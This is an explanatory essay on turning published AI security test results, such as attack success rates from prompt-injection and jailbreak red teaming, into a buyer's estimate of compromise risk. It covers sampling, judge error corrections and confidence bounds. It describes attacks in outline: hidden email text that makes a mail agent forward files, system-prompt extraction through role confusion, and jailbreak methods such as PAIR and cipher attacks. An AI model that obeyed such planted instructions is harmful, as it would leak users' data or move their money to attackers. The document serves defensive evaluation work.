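# Estimating the likelihood that an AI system will be compromised from security test results

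## What a likelihood of compromise is, and what security tests measure

Companies that supply AI systems attack their own products before release and publish how often the attacks worked. A firm that wants to use one of these systems needs to know the likelihood of compromise, which is the probability that somebody will break into the system, misuse it or put it out of service while the firm depends on it. The task is to estimate this probability from the published success rates. It matters most for agents, AI systems that act for a user by sending mail, running code or operating a browser, because an attacker who controls an agent can use whatever the agent can reach.

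The likelihood that a system will be compromised can differ greatly from what a security test measures. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the system card (the report of test results that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. One test covered 110 browser scenarios, each with a fixed goal for the attacker. Anthropic made ten attempts at each with its strongest safeguards on, and none succeeded. In another test, a trained attack program made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, against a more limited set of safeguards, and succeeded at least once in 36 of them. A firm that wants the model to handle its mail cannot determine its own risk from either result.

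The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, in 129 browser scenarios. Its headline suggested that the model may have solved the problem for browsers. But the attack program in Anthropic's September card succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, even with safeguards.

Providers also don't publish results in a common unit. When VentureBeat compared four providers in mid-2026, Anthropic gave attack success rates for four settings, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on its connectors (links to other applications), Google gave no figure for this kind of attack, and Meta used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI has since reported a robustness score of 97.13% for its model GPT-6 Sol against instructions planted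 in outside content. That score goes up as security improves, while Anthropic's rates go down. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 instead compares the model with its predecessor, reporting that it did about as well or better on every test of this kind. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Compromise and the three properties

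A compromise is an event in which an attacker makes an AI system break confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that no attacker alters the system's data, outputs or actions, and availability means that the service works when people need it. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies chapter written for the US Air Force, applies these terms from ordinary computer security to AI. Its committee wants testers to attack all three in the AI component, on top of the usual cybersecurity tests. The committee also defines a broader term, AI corruption, which includes accidents such as fog distorting a sensor's input. Compromise excludes accidents. An attacker may study the system and return with a better attack, so past frequencies are a less reliable guide to compromises than to accidents like fog.

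The most obvious breach of confidentiality is a leak of files. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. Integrity can be breached without leaking any secrets. For example, an assistant that pays invoices might read an email in which hidden text gives a new bank account for a supplier, and then pay the attacker. An attack on availability can be cruder, with the attacker sending requests that take the model a long time to process until the service slows down or the firm's budget runs out. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on office workflows, scores attacks by such consequences, including data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

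A defence of one property can weaken another. In tests by the security vendor Reco, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, against 1% for Claude Opus 4.8, yet the two models earned nearly the same safety score. An empty response reveals no secrets, but an attacker who can trigger one at will, by planting suspicious text where the model will read it, may be able to stop the service.

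Attackers can also bypass the model by using stolen passwords, insiders or flaws in the surrounding software, or by overloading the network. The National Academies committee judged that these older threats often dominate the new ones. A likelihood estimated from attacks on the model therefore covers only compromise through the model, and the firm has to use other evidence to add the likelihood of compromise by other routes.

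### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Most of the figures above concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Anthropic gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells the agent to send the past month's internal messages to an address the attacker has chosen. An agent that is summarising the inbox for its user reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker does not have to pick a victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises one of them.

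Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they take in text. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the security consultancy NVISO, explains that the model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream, with no built-in mark of which parts carry authority. Security writers call the attack indirect when the attacker's instructions arrive in a document or web page, and direct when the attacker types them into the chat. Here "prompt injection" means the indirect kind.

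A jailbreak is an attempt, normally by the user, to get a model past its safeguards or instructions, whereas in prompt injection the user is normally the victim. NVISO describes a chatbot whose one rule was never to reveal its internal instructions. Its makers had tested it against known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user extracted the instructions with a variation on a familiar trick, confusing the model about who was playing which role. A public chatbot has to withstand jailbreak attempts from thousands of curious users. An assistant open only to a firm's staff faces fewer of them, but it reads whatever strangers send, which may include prompt injections.

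### Kinds of security test and what they yield

Conventional penetration testers try to get in through login pages, servers and access rules. They find specific holes that engineers can reproduce and close. This kind of testing still applies to the ordinary software around a model. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes security standards, tells testers to bypass the model and send forged commands straight to the layer that checks an agent's permissions. If that layer lets a forbidden command through even once, the test has shown that it has a flaw.

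Fixed benchmarks replay a stored collection of attacks and count how many succeed. The security firm Gray Swan built one from its public contests, in which participants wrote prompt injections against leading models. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked across several models. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards specific to prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. It also warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) calls the commonly used robustness tests saturated, meaning that the company's latest models score so well that the tests no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

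In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker and change their approach as they learn. In Gray Swan's contests, the attackers are people. Gray Swan's Shade, which broke the 40 coding scenarios, is an automated attacker that the company trained on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models. OpenAI trained another, GPT-Red, specifically for red teaming. For its browser extension, Anthropic has used an internal attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Red teaming yields success rates too, along with the successful attacks, which the provider can use to repair the model. The success rate depends heavily on how good the attacker was. Against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, an older version of Shade succeeded in about 9% of attempts, while a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in about 57%.

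Bug bounties pay outsiders for flaws they report. They produce a list of reports or, when nobody finds anything, a count of hours spent without success. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that an external bounty had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. Within days, according to HEAL Security, a well-known jailbreaker announced a bypass. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others held only public information. The two sides disagreed about what counts as a success, and knowing the number of hours does not resolve that disagreement. Industry-wide totals are even harder to use. NVISO cites a 540% rise in valid prompt-injection reports to bounty platforms in 2025, but nobody can convert that rise into a probability without knowing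 how many people searched how many products.

A benchmark or a red team has to report a rate because a language model can respond differently to the same input each time. A function that computes a discount returns the same number on every run, so one wrong result proves a fault. But a model that resisted a malicious email in one run may follow its instructions in the next. OWASP therefore tells testers to run each test several times and report how often the attack worked, instead of a single pass or fail.

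Testing each scenario only once can miss weak ones, as the browser test of Fable 5.1 shows. With safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in ten of the scenarios. Attacks worked in 29 of the 100 attempts on those ten, so with one attempt per scenario, Anthropic would have expected to find about three weak scenarios instead of ten. Testers can make a model's answers more repeatable by fixing its settings, but the model can still fall for an attack that nobody tried.

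### The quantity a buyer needs

The calculation from here on uses an invented example. A firm of 200 people gives its staff a mail assistant, an agent that reads incoming mail, searches the firm's files and can send messages. The firm receives 600,000 emails a year from outside. The assistant's provider has tested it in 50 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Two of the 500 attempts succeeded, both in the same scenario, and the provider advertises an attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded) of 0.4%.

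The firm needs to know the probability that specified attackers will cause a specified compromise in a specified deployment over a specified period. The number is meaningless if any of these four parts is missing. For the mail assistant, one example is the probability that, within twelve months, an outsider with no account at the firm will use an email to make the assistant send confidential files to an outside address.

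Test results depend on how the model is deployed. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The model named in a test may also not be the one that answers every request. When the stronger Shade attacked Fable 5.1 without safeguards, a filter for cybersecurity content rerouted about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in that run came through the older model, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Because a buyer gets the whole system, including the rerouting, OWASP wants tests to use the same versions, tools, permissions and settings as the live system.

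The attackers matter as much, and a threat model describes who they are, what access, knowledge and resources they have, and what they want. Anthropic describes the threat model for its coding and computer-use tests as deliberately permissive, because the attack program practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, while real attackers usually do not know the target's set-up and risk detection each time they try. This is a fair reason to expect lower rates of compromise in ordinary use, but a weaker one when the attacker is a patient criminal. No Starch Press' *AI Threats* describes a fraud, involving no AI, that cost a mining company millions of dollars in 2024. Almost a year earlier, the criminals had set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and working room service, to get at guests' computers through the Wi-Fi. They took over the chief executive's mailbox and used it to order payments.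 Criminals willing to prepare this much will also learn how a firm has set up its mail assistant if the prize is large enough.

The period and the kind of compromise are easier to overlook. A success rate per attempt doesn't specify a period, so the same 0.4% applies to a one-month trial and to five years of use. A count of successes also doesn't distinguish between kinds of compromise. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

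Five quantities lead from the provider's test to the firm's target.

| Quantity | Meaning for the mail assistant | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Probability that one hostile mail gets the assistant to follow its instructions | The provider's tests |
| Success per campaign | Probability that one attacker, over all the mails they send for one goal, succeeds at least once | Tests with repeated attempts, plus a view of how long attackers persist |
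| Number of campaigns | How many attackers try this firm in a year | The firm's own records and reports of incidents elsewhere |
| Failure of the other defences | Probability that mail filters, limits on outside recipients and watchful staff all fail to stop the attack | Tests of the firm's own set-up |
| Consequence for each property | Whether files leak, messages change or the service stops, and how badly | The firm's knowledge of what the assistant can reach |

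The provider can measure the first quantity and part of the second. The others depend mostly on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If the provider ran its tests with a filter switched on, the measured rate already includes the filter's effect, so a deployer that counts the same filter among its other defences counts it twice.

Practitioners already combine the later quantities by judgement. Under OWASP's guide, a system fails its test if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is to reach the system, but a fast response to an alert can be enough for it to pass. For prompt injection, OWASP bases that likelihood on whether an attacker can insert text unnoticed into the data the system reads. An attacker can do this to a mail assistant with little more than the user's email address.

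Skipping the middle of the chain produces meaningless estimates in either direction. Multiplying the invented 0.4% by the firm's 600,000 mails gives 2,400 compromises a year, but the 0.4% applies only to mails that contain an attack, and nearly all of the firm's mails are harmless ones from customers, suppliers and newsletters. Taking 0.4% as the firm's risk for the year is also wrong, because an attacker whose first mail fails can send another.

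## What an attack success rate estimates

The invented provider has since run a larger test of the mail assistant, and the rest of the calculation uses the results of that test, which are also invented. The test covers 60 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded once in one scenario, twice in another, three times in a third, and never in the other 57.

Six of the 600 attempts succeeded, which gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%. At least one attempt succeeded in three of the 60 scenarios, which gives an ASR of 5%. The 1% estimates how often a single attempt works, and the 5% estimates how often an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once. A careful provider would call the 5% an "ASR at 10", since ASR at N is the share of scenarios in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The gap can be much wider. Anthropic reports that an older version of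 Gray Swan's attack program Shade, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts but in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5%).

### The probability behind the rate

The count of six in 600 is undisputed, but a buyer wants to know about future attempts and has to treat the test as a sample of them, much as doctors treat the patients in a trial as a sample of patients in general. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains what such a sample can represent. The observed rate estimates what the paper calls the attack success probability, which has a definite value only after the tester settles three things.

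One is the success criteria, meaning which responses or actions count as a success. If the mail assistant drafts a message with a confidential file attached but waits for the user to press "send", the provider has to decide whether the attacker has won. Another is the distribution of attacker goals: what attackers want from the system, and how often they want each thing. The last is the conditions, which include the attacker's access, knowledge and resources. For a single attempt, the definition in symbols is

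α = Pr[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ]

where P is a goal drawn at random from the distribution, L(P) is the system's response when someone attacks it with that goal, and s equals 1 if the response meets the success criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues write this for jailbreaks, where the goal is a forbidden request, but they intend the approach for other kinds of red teaming as well. For prompt injection, a scenario takes the place of the request.

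Testers have no direct access to the distribution or to s, so they use a finite list of scenarios in place of the distribution and a judge (the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) in place of s. If the mail assistant's provider wrote 50 of its 60 scenarios about leaked files and none about altered invoices, its 1% is an estimate for attackers who never try to alter invoices.

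From this, Chouldechova and colleagues derive two requirements for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the probabilities behind the rates are worth comparing. Their example of a failure is a trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a problem that adding patients would not fix. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own probability.

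An attack success rate can be invalid because of the requests chosen for the test. One widely cited study tested models on 160 requests that were supposed to break providers' usage policies, and reported that jailbreaks for political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy and found that complying with one would clearly break it, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. Several only asked whether the model could do something. A prompt-injection test has the same weakness if its hidden text asks for something trivial, such as a cheerful greeting at the end of a summary. Hardly anyone would call that a compromise, even though the assistant followed an outsider's instruction.

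### Repeated sampling and temperature

Attack success rates are not directly comparable when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported 89% success for their own method, which only varies the settings the model uses to pick its words, and 31% for an established method that computes a string of characters to add to the request. But the 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and having a scoring model choose the most promising one for the judge, while the 31% came from one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

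Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries. Using the same 100 harmful requests and 49 combinations of settings, they collected 49 responses to each request under each combination from the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. Temperature, the setting that matters most here, controls how random the choice of each word is. They also tried temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, above the original study's maximum of 1.0.

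For the 13B model, the success rate with a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the ASR at 49 rose with temperature throughout. This is possible because the single-response rate is an average, which doesn't show how success is spread over the requests. Suppose that 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and 80 never do. The rate is then 20% with either one response or 49. If each request instead succeeds one time in five, the rate is still 20% with one response but practically 100% with 49. Raising the temperature moved the model part of the way from the first pattern towards the second: many requests became less likely to succeed, but more went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The results for the smaller 7B model were less clear-cut, because its single-response rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

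Extra tries alone can therefore make a crude attack look sophisticated. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests from the earlier study without any jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, and got an 83% success rate. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% with about as many tries, although under a different judge. The effect also appears at lower temperatures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered requests to the same model 100 times each at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. A judge model found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the share at about 42%.

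A provider that reports the results of a clever attack over many attempts should therefore also report the results of a plain attack over the same number of attempts. For the mail assistant, the plain attack might be an email that simply asks for the files.

### How reliably one attack works

A test can also repeat each attack unchanged and record how often it works. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times. Most attacks had success rates near zero, but a smaller group worked fairly often.

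Trying each attack once would have given about the same average, because a single try per attack estimates the mean of the 384 rates. But it would not have distinguished attacks that work reliably from those that happened to work once. Freenor and colleagues showed that this distinction is useful to an attacker. They picked pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different success rates, and had a model use the contrast to improve the attack generator's instructions. The improved generator beat one that had learned from pairs sorted by a single success or failure.

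The experiment is narrow because GPT-4o generated the attacks, played the target and judged the results. Any blind spot it has as a judge affects all 384 rates. Fuel iX, a TELUS Digital product, funded the work. But averages can hide weak scenarios whichever model is used. The mail assistant's average success rate was 1%, yet three attempts in ten succeeded in one scenario. An attacker who finds that scenario is not hindered by the 57 in which every attempt failed.

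The provider should also say what its ten attempts were. If they were ten copies of one email, three successes suggest that this email works about 30% of the time. If they were ten different emails, three of them may work every time and the other seven never. An attacker who had one of those three would succeed on the first try.

### Other choices that change the rate

Changing the test scenarios can more than double an unchanged model's attack success rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports July 2026 rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from public contests. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% and 6.5% for the same models. The September results added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and for the first time Anthropic's filters could reroute some requests to an older model. The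 rerouting probably didn't raise Fable 5's rate, because attacks succeeded slightly less often on its rerouted requests (1.13%) than on those it answered itself (1.43%).

The attacker's skill and the provider's safeguards can matter much more than that. These are the results for Opus 5 with step-by-step reasoning switched on, in the same 40 coding scenarios. The safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it.

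| Attack program | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Shade | On | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Older Shade | Off | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Newer Shade | On | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Newer Shade | Off | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

Both 0.39% and 90.93% are accurate attack success rates for Opus 5 in coding. The ranking of two models can also change with the attacker. Without probes, Opus 5 had a lower attack success rate than Fable 5.1 against the older Shade (2.68% vs. 9.26%) but a higher one against the newer Shade (90.93% vs. 56.87%). Much of this reflects rerouting, because in the older test, among requests that got a valid response, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5.

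The success rate also depends on the model's own settings. Without probes, attacks by the newer Shade succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.47% of attempts when the model reasoned before acting and in 40.30% when it did not. The reported settings may also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that its runs labelled "without thinking" for earlier system cards had used thinking, because Anthropic's newest models think by default unless the tester explicitly turns it off. Anthropic corrected the figures in the September card.

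An attack's success rate also depends on the attack's settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran a jailbreak called PAIR, in which one model keeps rewording a request until another complies, with three sets of instructions and one to three rounds of rewording. On the open model Mistral-7B, the best of the nine combinations succeeded for 69% of 100 requests, and the average was 39.7%. With three rounds, 88% of the requests succeeded under at least one set of instructions, because each set worked on requests that the others missed. For another attack, which teaches the model a cipher, the best of 36 variants succeeded for 81% of requests and the average variant for about 16%, but every request succeeded with at least one variant. Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish the best rate, the average, and the share of requests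 that succeed under at least one configuration. The last figure is the relevant one for a firm facing attackers who can try several approaches, as long as the firm also considers how many attempts it took.

The number of attempts and their arrangement can also decide which attack looks more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Rewriting led 64% to 32% when it had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and the story had one response. The story led 66% to 16% when it had five responses and rewriting had one search. The experiment changed two things about rewriting at once, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts.

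### Errors by the judge

All of these figures depend on the method used to judge success. The crudest method is a program that searches for refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, on three models with 50 requests each. The refusal-phrase method counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes, while a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the final answers from one of the three models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

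Judging is easier with agents because many of their actions leave a trace. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside each test environment checks whether the agent carried out the injected instruction. A similar program could check whether the mail assistant sent a file to the attacker's address, but it would miss an assistant that pasted the file's contents into an ordinary reply unless the program's author had anticipated that. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for them, therefore uses a program to find the violations that can be verified mechanically and then a model to review the remaining cases.

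A tester who knows how often a judge errs can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of real failures that it recognises. The observed rate consists of the real successes that the judge caught and the failures that it took for successes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

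true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on hand-labelled cases, and add a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the test and the labelled set. The correction requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which means the judge must do better than chance.

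Suppose that the mail assistant's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, two more invented figures. Correcting the observed rate of 1.0% for the judge's errors gives (0.010 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.895, or about 0.56%. About three of the six successes that the judge counted in 600 attempts were probably false alarms, because it mistakes one failure in 200 for a success. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern for rare violations on online platforms, where false alarms account for most of the error. With the mail assistant's judge, the observed rate overstates any true rate below about 4.8% and understates any above it.

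False alarms inflate the rate per scenario even more. If the judge's errors are independent, a perfectly safe scenario has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts. Sixty such scenarios would produce about three apparent failures, or the same 5% that the provider observed. (The pattern of successes is evidence against this explanation, since two or three false alarms in one scenario would be unlikely.) The chance of a false alarm in a scenario grows with the number of attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which an attack that submits many random variations of a request had the highest success rate of those tested before correction for false alarms, and the lowest afterward.

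At low rates the correction is also very sensitive to its inputs. If the specificity were 99.0% instead of 99.5%, the mail assistant's corrected rate would be zero, and if it were 100%, the rate would be 1.1%. Telling 99.0% from 99.5% would require labeling many hundreds of failed attempts by hand, whereas reading the six apparent successes takes an afternoon at most. In the invented case, a member of the provider's staff has read all six and confirmed them, so the later steps still use the 1% and the 5%.

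Checking the attacks that a judge marked as successful doesn't reveal the successes it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. When a judge this insensitive reports a success rate of 0%, the true rate could be almost anything, and only human review of a sample of the supposed failures can narrow it down.

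Jailbreak judges can make enough errors to dominate the measured success rate. The combined models that judge responses in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of the hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With this judge, a system that never gave a hazardous answer would still have a measured attack success rate of about 38%. The correction divides by 0.457 here, so it more than doubles any error in the observed rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable as this divisor shrinks. The benchmark's documentation advises against reading the rates as precise estimates, and the benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference instead. *ScopeBench* leads with its uncorrected figures and gives the corrected ones beside them to show how much the judge's errors could matter. Providers would do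 well to report both, so that readers can see the raw count and the assumptions behind the adjustment.

### When two providers' rates can be compared

Even when two providers run the same test with the same judge, their success rates may not be comparable, because the judge can make different errors on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other, so the observed rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a published test of two Claude models in which changing the judge reversed the ranking. A judge that applied fixed rules put Claude Haiku at 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40%, while ChatGPT as judge put them at 64% and 36%. *MT-JailBench* (2026) likewise found that success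 rates fell, sharply for some attacks, when three judges had to agree.

A buyer can reasonably compare the rates of two providers if all of the following hold.

- Both count the same event as a success, with a similar consequence for the victim.
- The scenarios represent the same range of attacker goals and are about equally hard.
- The attacker was equally skilled and had equal practice against each system.
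- Both rates use the same number of attempts and the same unit, either attempts or scenarios.
- Both systems ran as customers would use them, including safeguards, rerouting and reasoning settings.
- Somebody has checked the judge's errors on each system separately.

Very few published pairs of figures can be meaningfully compared. OpenAI's robustness score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol implies a 2.87% attack success rate, though it is unclear what was counted. This isn't comparable to the similar 2.68% for Opus 5 in the older coding test, because the two figures come from different scenarios and different attackers.

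Gray Swan's benchmark comes closer to a fair comparison. At 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 4.8% for Opus 5, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Every model faced the same attacks, except that one was not tested on the graphical interface scenarios. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the contests, since contestants tailor their attacks to their targets. The Claude models ran without their protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that the others ran as offered to the public, possibly with protections of their own, which would have put Claude at a disadvantage. The results support the conclusion that Opus 5 resists this collection of attacks better than most of its competitors do. They give no reason to expect the same ratios against an attacker who writes new attacks for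 each system.

When rates differ only in how the provider counted, a buyer can sometimes correct the comparison, but only with the results of every scenario. Suppose a rival of the mail assistant's provider also advertises a rate of 5%, or three of the same 60 scenarios (again an invented figure). The two systems look equally secure, but the rival allowed five attempts per scenario instead of ten. If the attacker did not learn from one attempt to the next, the mail assistant's ASR at 5 can be calculated from its existing results. Five attempts picked at random from the ten would include a success with a probability of 50% in the scenario where one attempt succeeded, 78% in the one where two did and 92% in the one where three did. The expected number of scenarios with a success is therefore 2.19 out of 60, or 3.7%, which is lower than the rival's 5%.

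## How much a low or zero success count proves

Three successes in 60 scenarios is a small count. If attacks succeed in 5% of such scenarios, a fresh set of 60 could easily produce one success or five, so the gap between the mail assistant's 3.7% and its rival's 5% may be chance. A system with a real flaw can also get a count of zero on a short test by luck.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

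(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the success rate. Doctors have used it for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications in more than 30 patients. Drug companies use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect not seen in trials.

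If all 600 attempts on the mail assistant had failed, the upper bound would have been 3/600, or 0.5%. A single success would have raised it to about 0.8%. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% of scenarios.

A 95% upper bound of 0.5% means that if the true rate were 0.5% or more, the chance of all 600 attempts failing would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.5%. That probability also depends on what the buyer knew about the system before the test, which the calculation does not include.

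The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. A system with a true rate of 0.4% would pass all 600 attempts 9% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.0001% would nearly always pass, so a clean result is compatible with both. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that using the rule to assign frequencies can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. In security, the rule can more easily make compromise look rarer than it is, because the bound falls with every failed attempt, however poor. If an unskilled attacker makes 3,000 weak attempts and all of them fail, the bound is 0.1%, but it applies only to attempts like those.

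### Intervals when some attacks succeed

When the count is above zero, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. The mail assistant's six successes in 600 attempts give a rate of 1% per attempt, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2.2%. The lower end is the rate at which six or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which six or fewer would. Its three successes in 60 scenarios give a rate of 5% per scenario, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 14%.

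The rival's three successes in 60 attempts give the same interval of 1% to 14%, so the buyer has almost no basis for ranking the two systems. Comparing two systems takes far more data than putting bounds on one system's failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that difference about 23% of the time.

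If none of n attacks succeeds, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is zero however large n is, a limitation that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The upper end is about 3.7/n, rather than the 3/n given by the rule of three, because the two-sided interval leaves 2.5% above its upper end and the rule of three leaves 5%. Providers should state which convention they use.

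### Repeated attempts at one scenario

The interval of 0.4% to 2.2% was calculated as if the mail assistant's 600 attempts were independent, but they are not. All six successes came from three scenarios. After nine attempts fail in one scenario, the result of the tenth is fairly predictable, so it adds less information than a first attempt at a new scenario would.

Kaur gives the standard correction, which survey statisticians use when they interview several members of the same household:

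effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the results within a scenario are. If results within a scenario are no more alike than results from different scenarios, ρ is 0 and the mail assistant's effective sample is the full 600. If all ten attempts at each scenario end the same way, ρ is 1 and the effective sample is 60, the number of scenarios.

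The mail assistant lies between these extremes. Comparing the variation between scenarios with the variation within them gives a ρ of about 0.14. The divisor is then about 2.3 and the effective sample size about 260, so the uncertainty interval should be roughly one and a half times as wide as the simple one. This figure is rough because the estimate of ρ depends on three scenarios. Kaur also advises against using the effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model accounts for the clustering directly by letting each scenario have its own success rate.

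Kaur's real example is the card that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with an interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But users receive individual responses, and a reader cannot work out the rate per response because the card did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were harmful, so the harmful responses were clearly clustered.

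### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

A published result of zero shows how much the choice of unit matters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a new default for the company's coding agent, which had previously asked its user to approve actions by default. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment, while separate probes scan what the agent reads for planted instructions.

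Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this arrangement against prompt injection. The firm made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. An attack counted as a success if it led to an action that would have done the user irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords. None of the 720 attempts against Claude Fable 5 succeeded, nor did any against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

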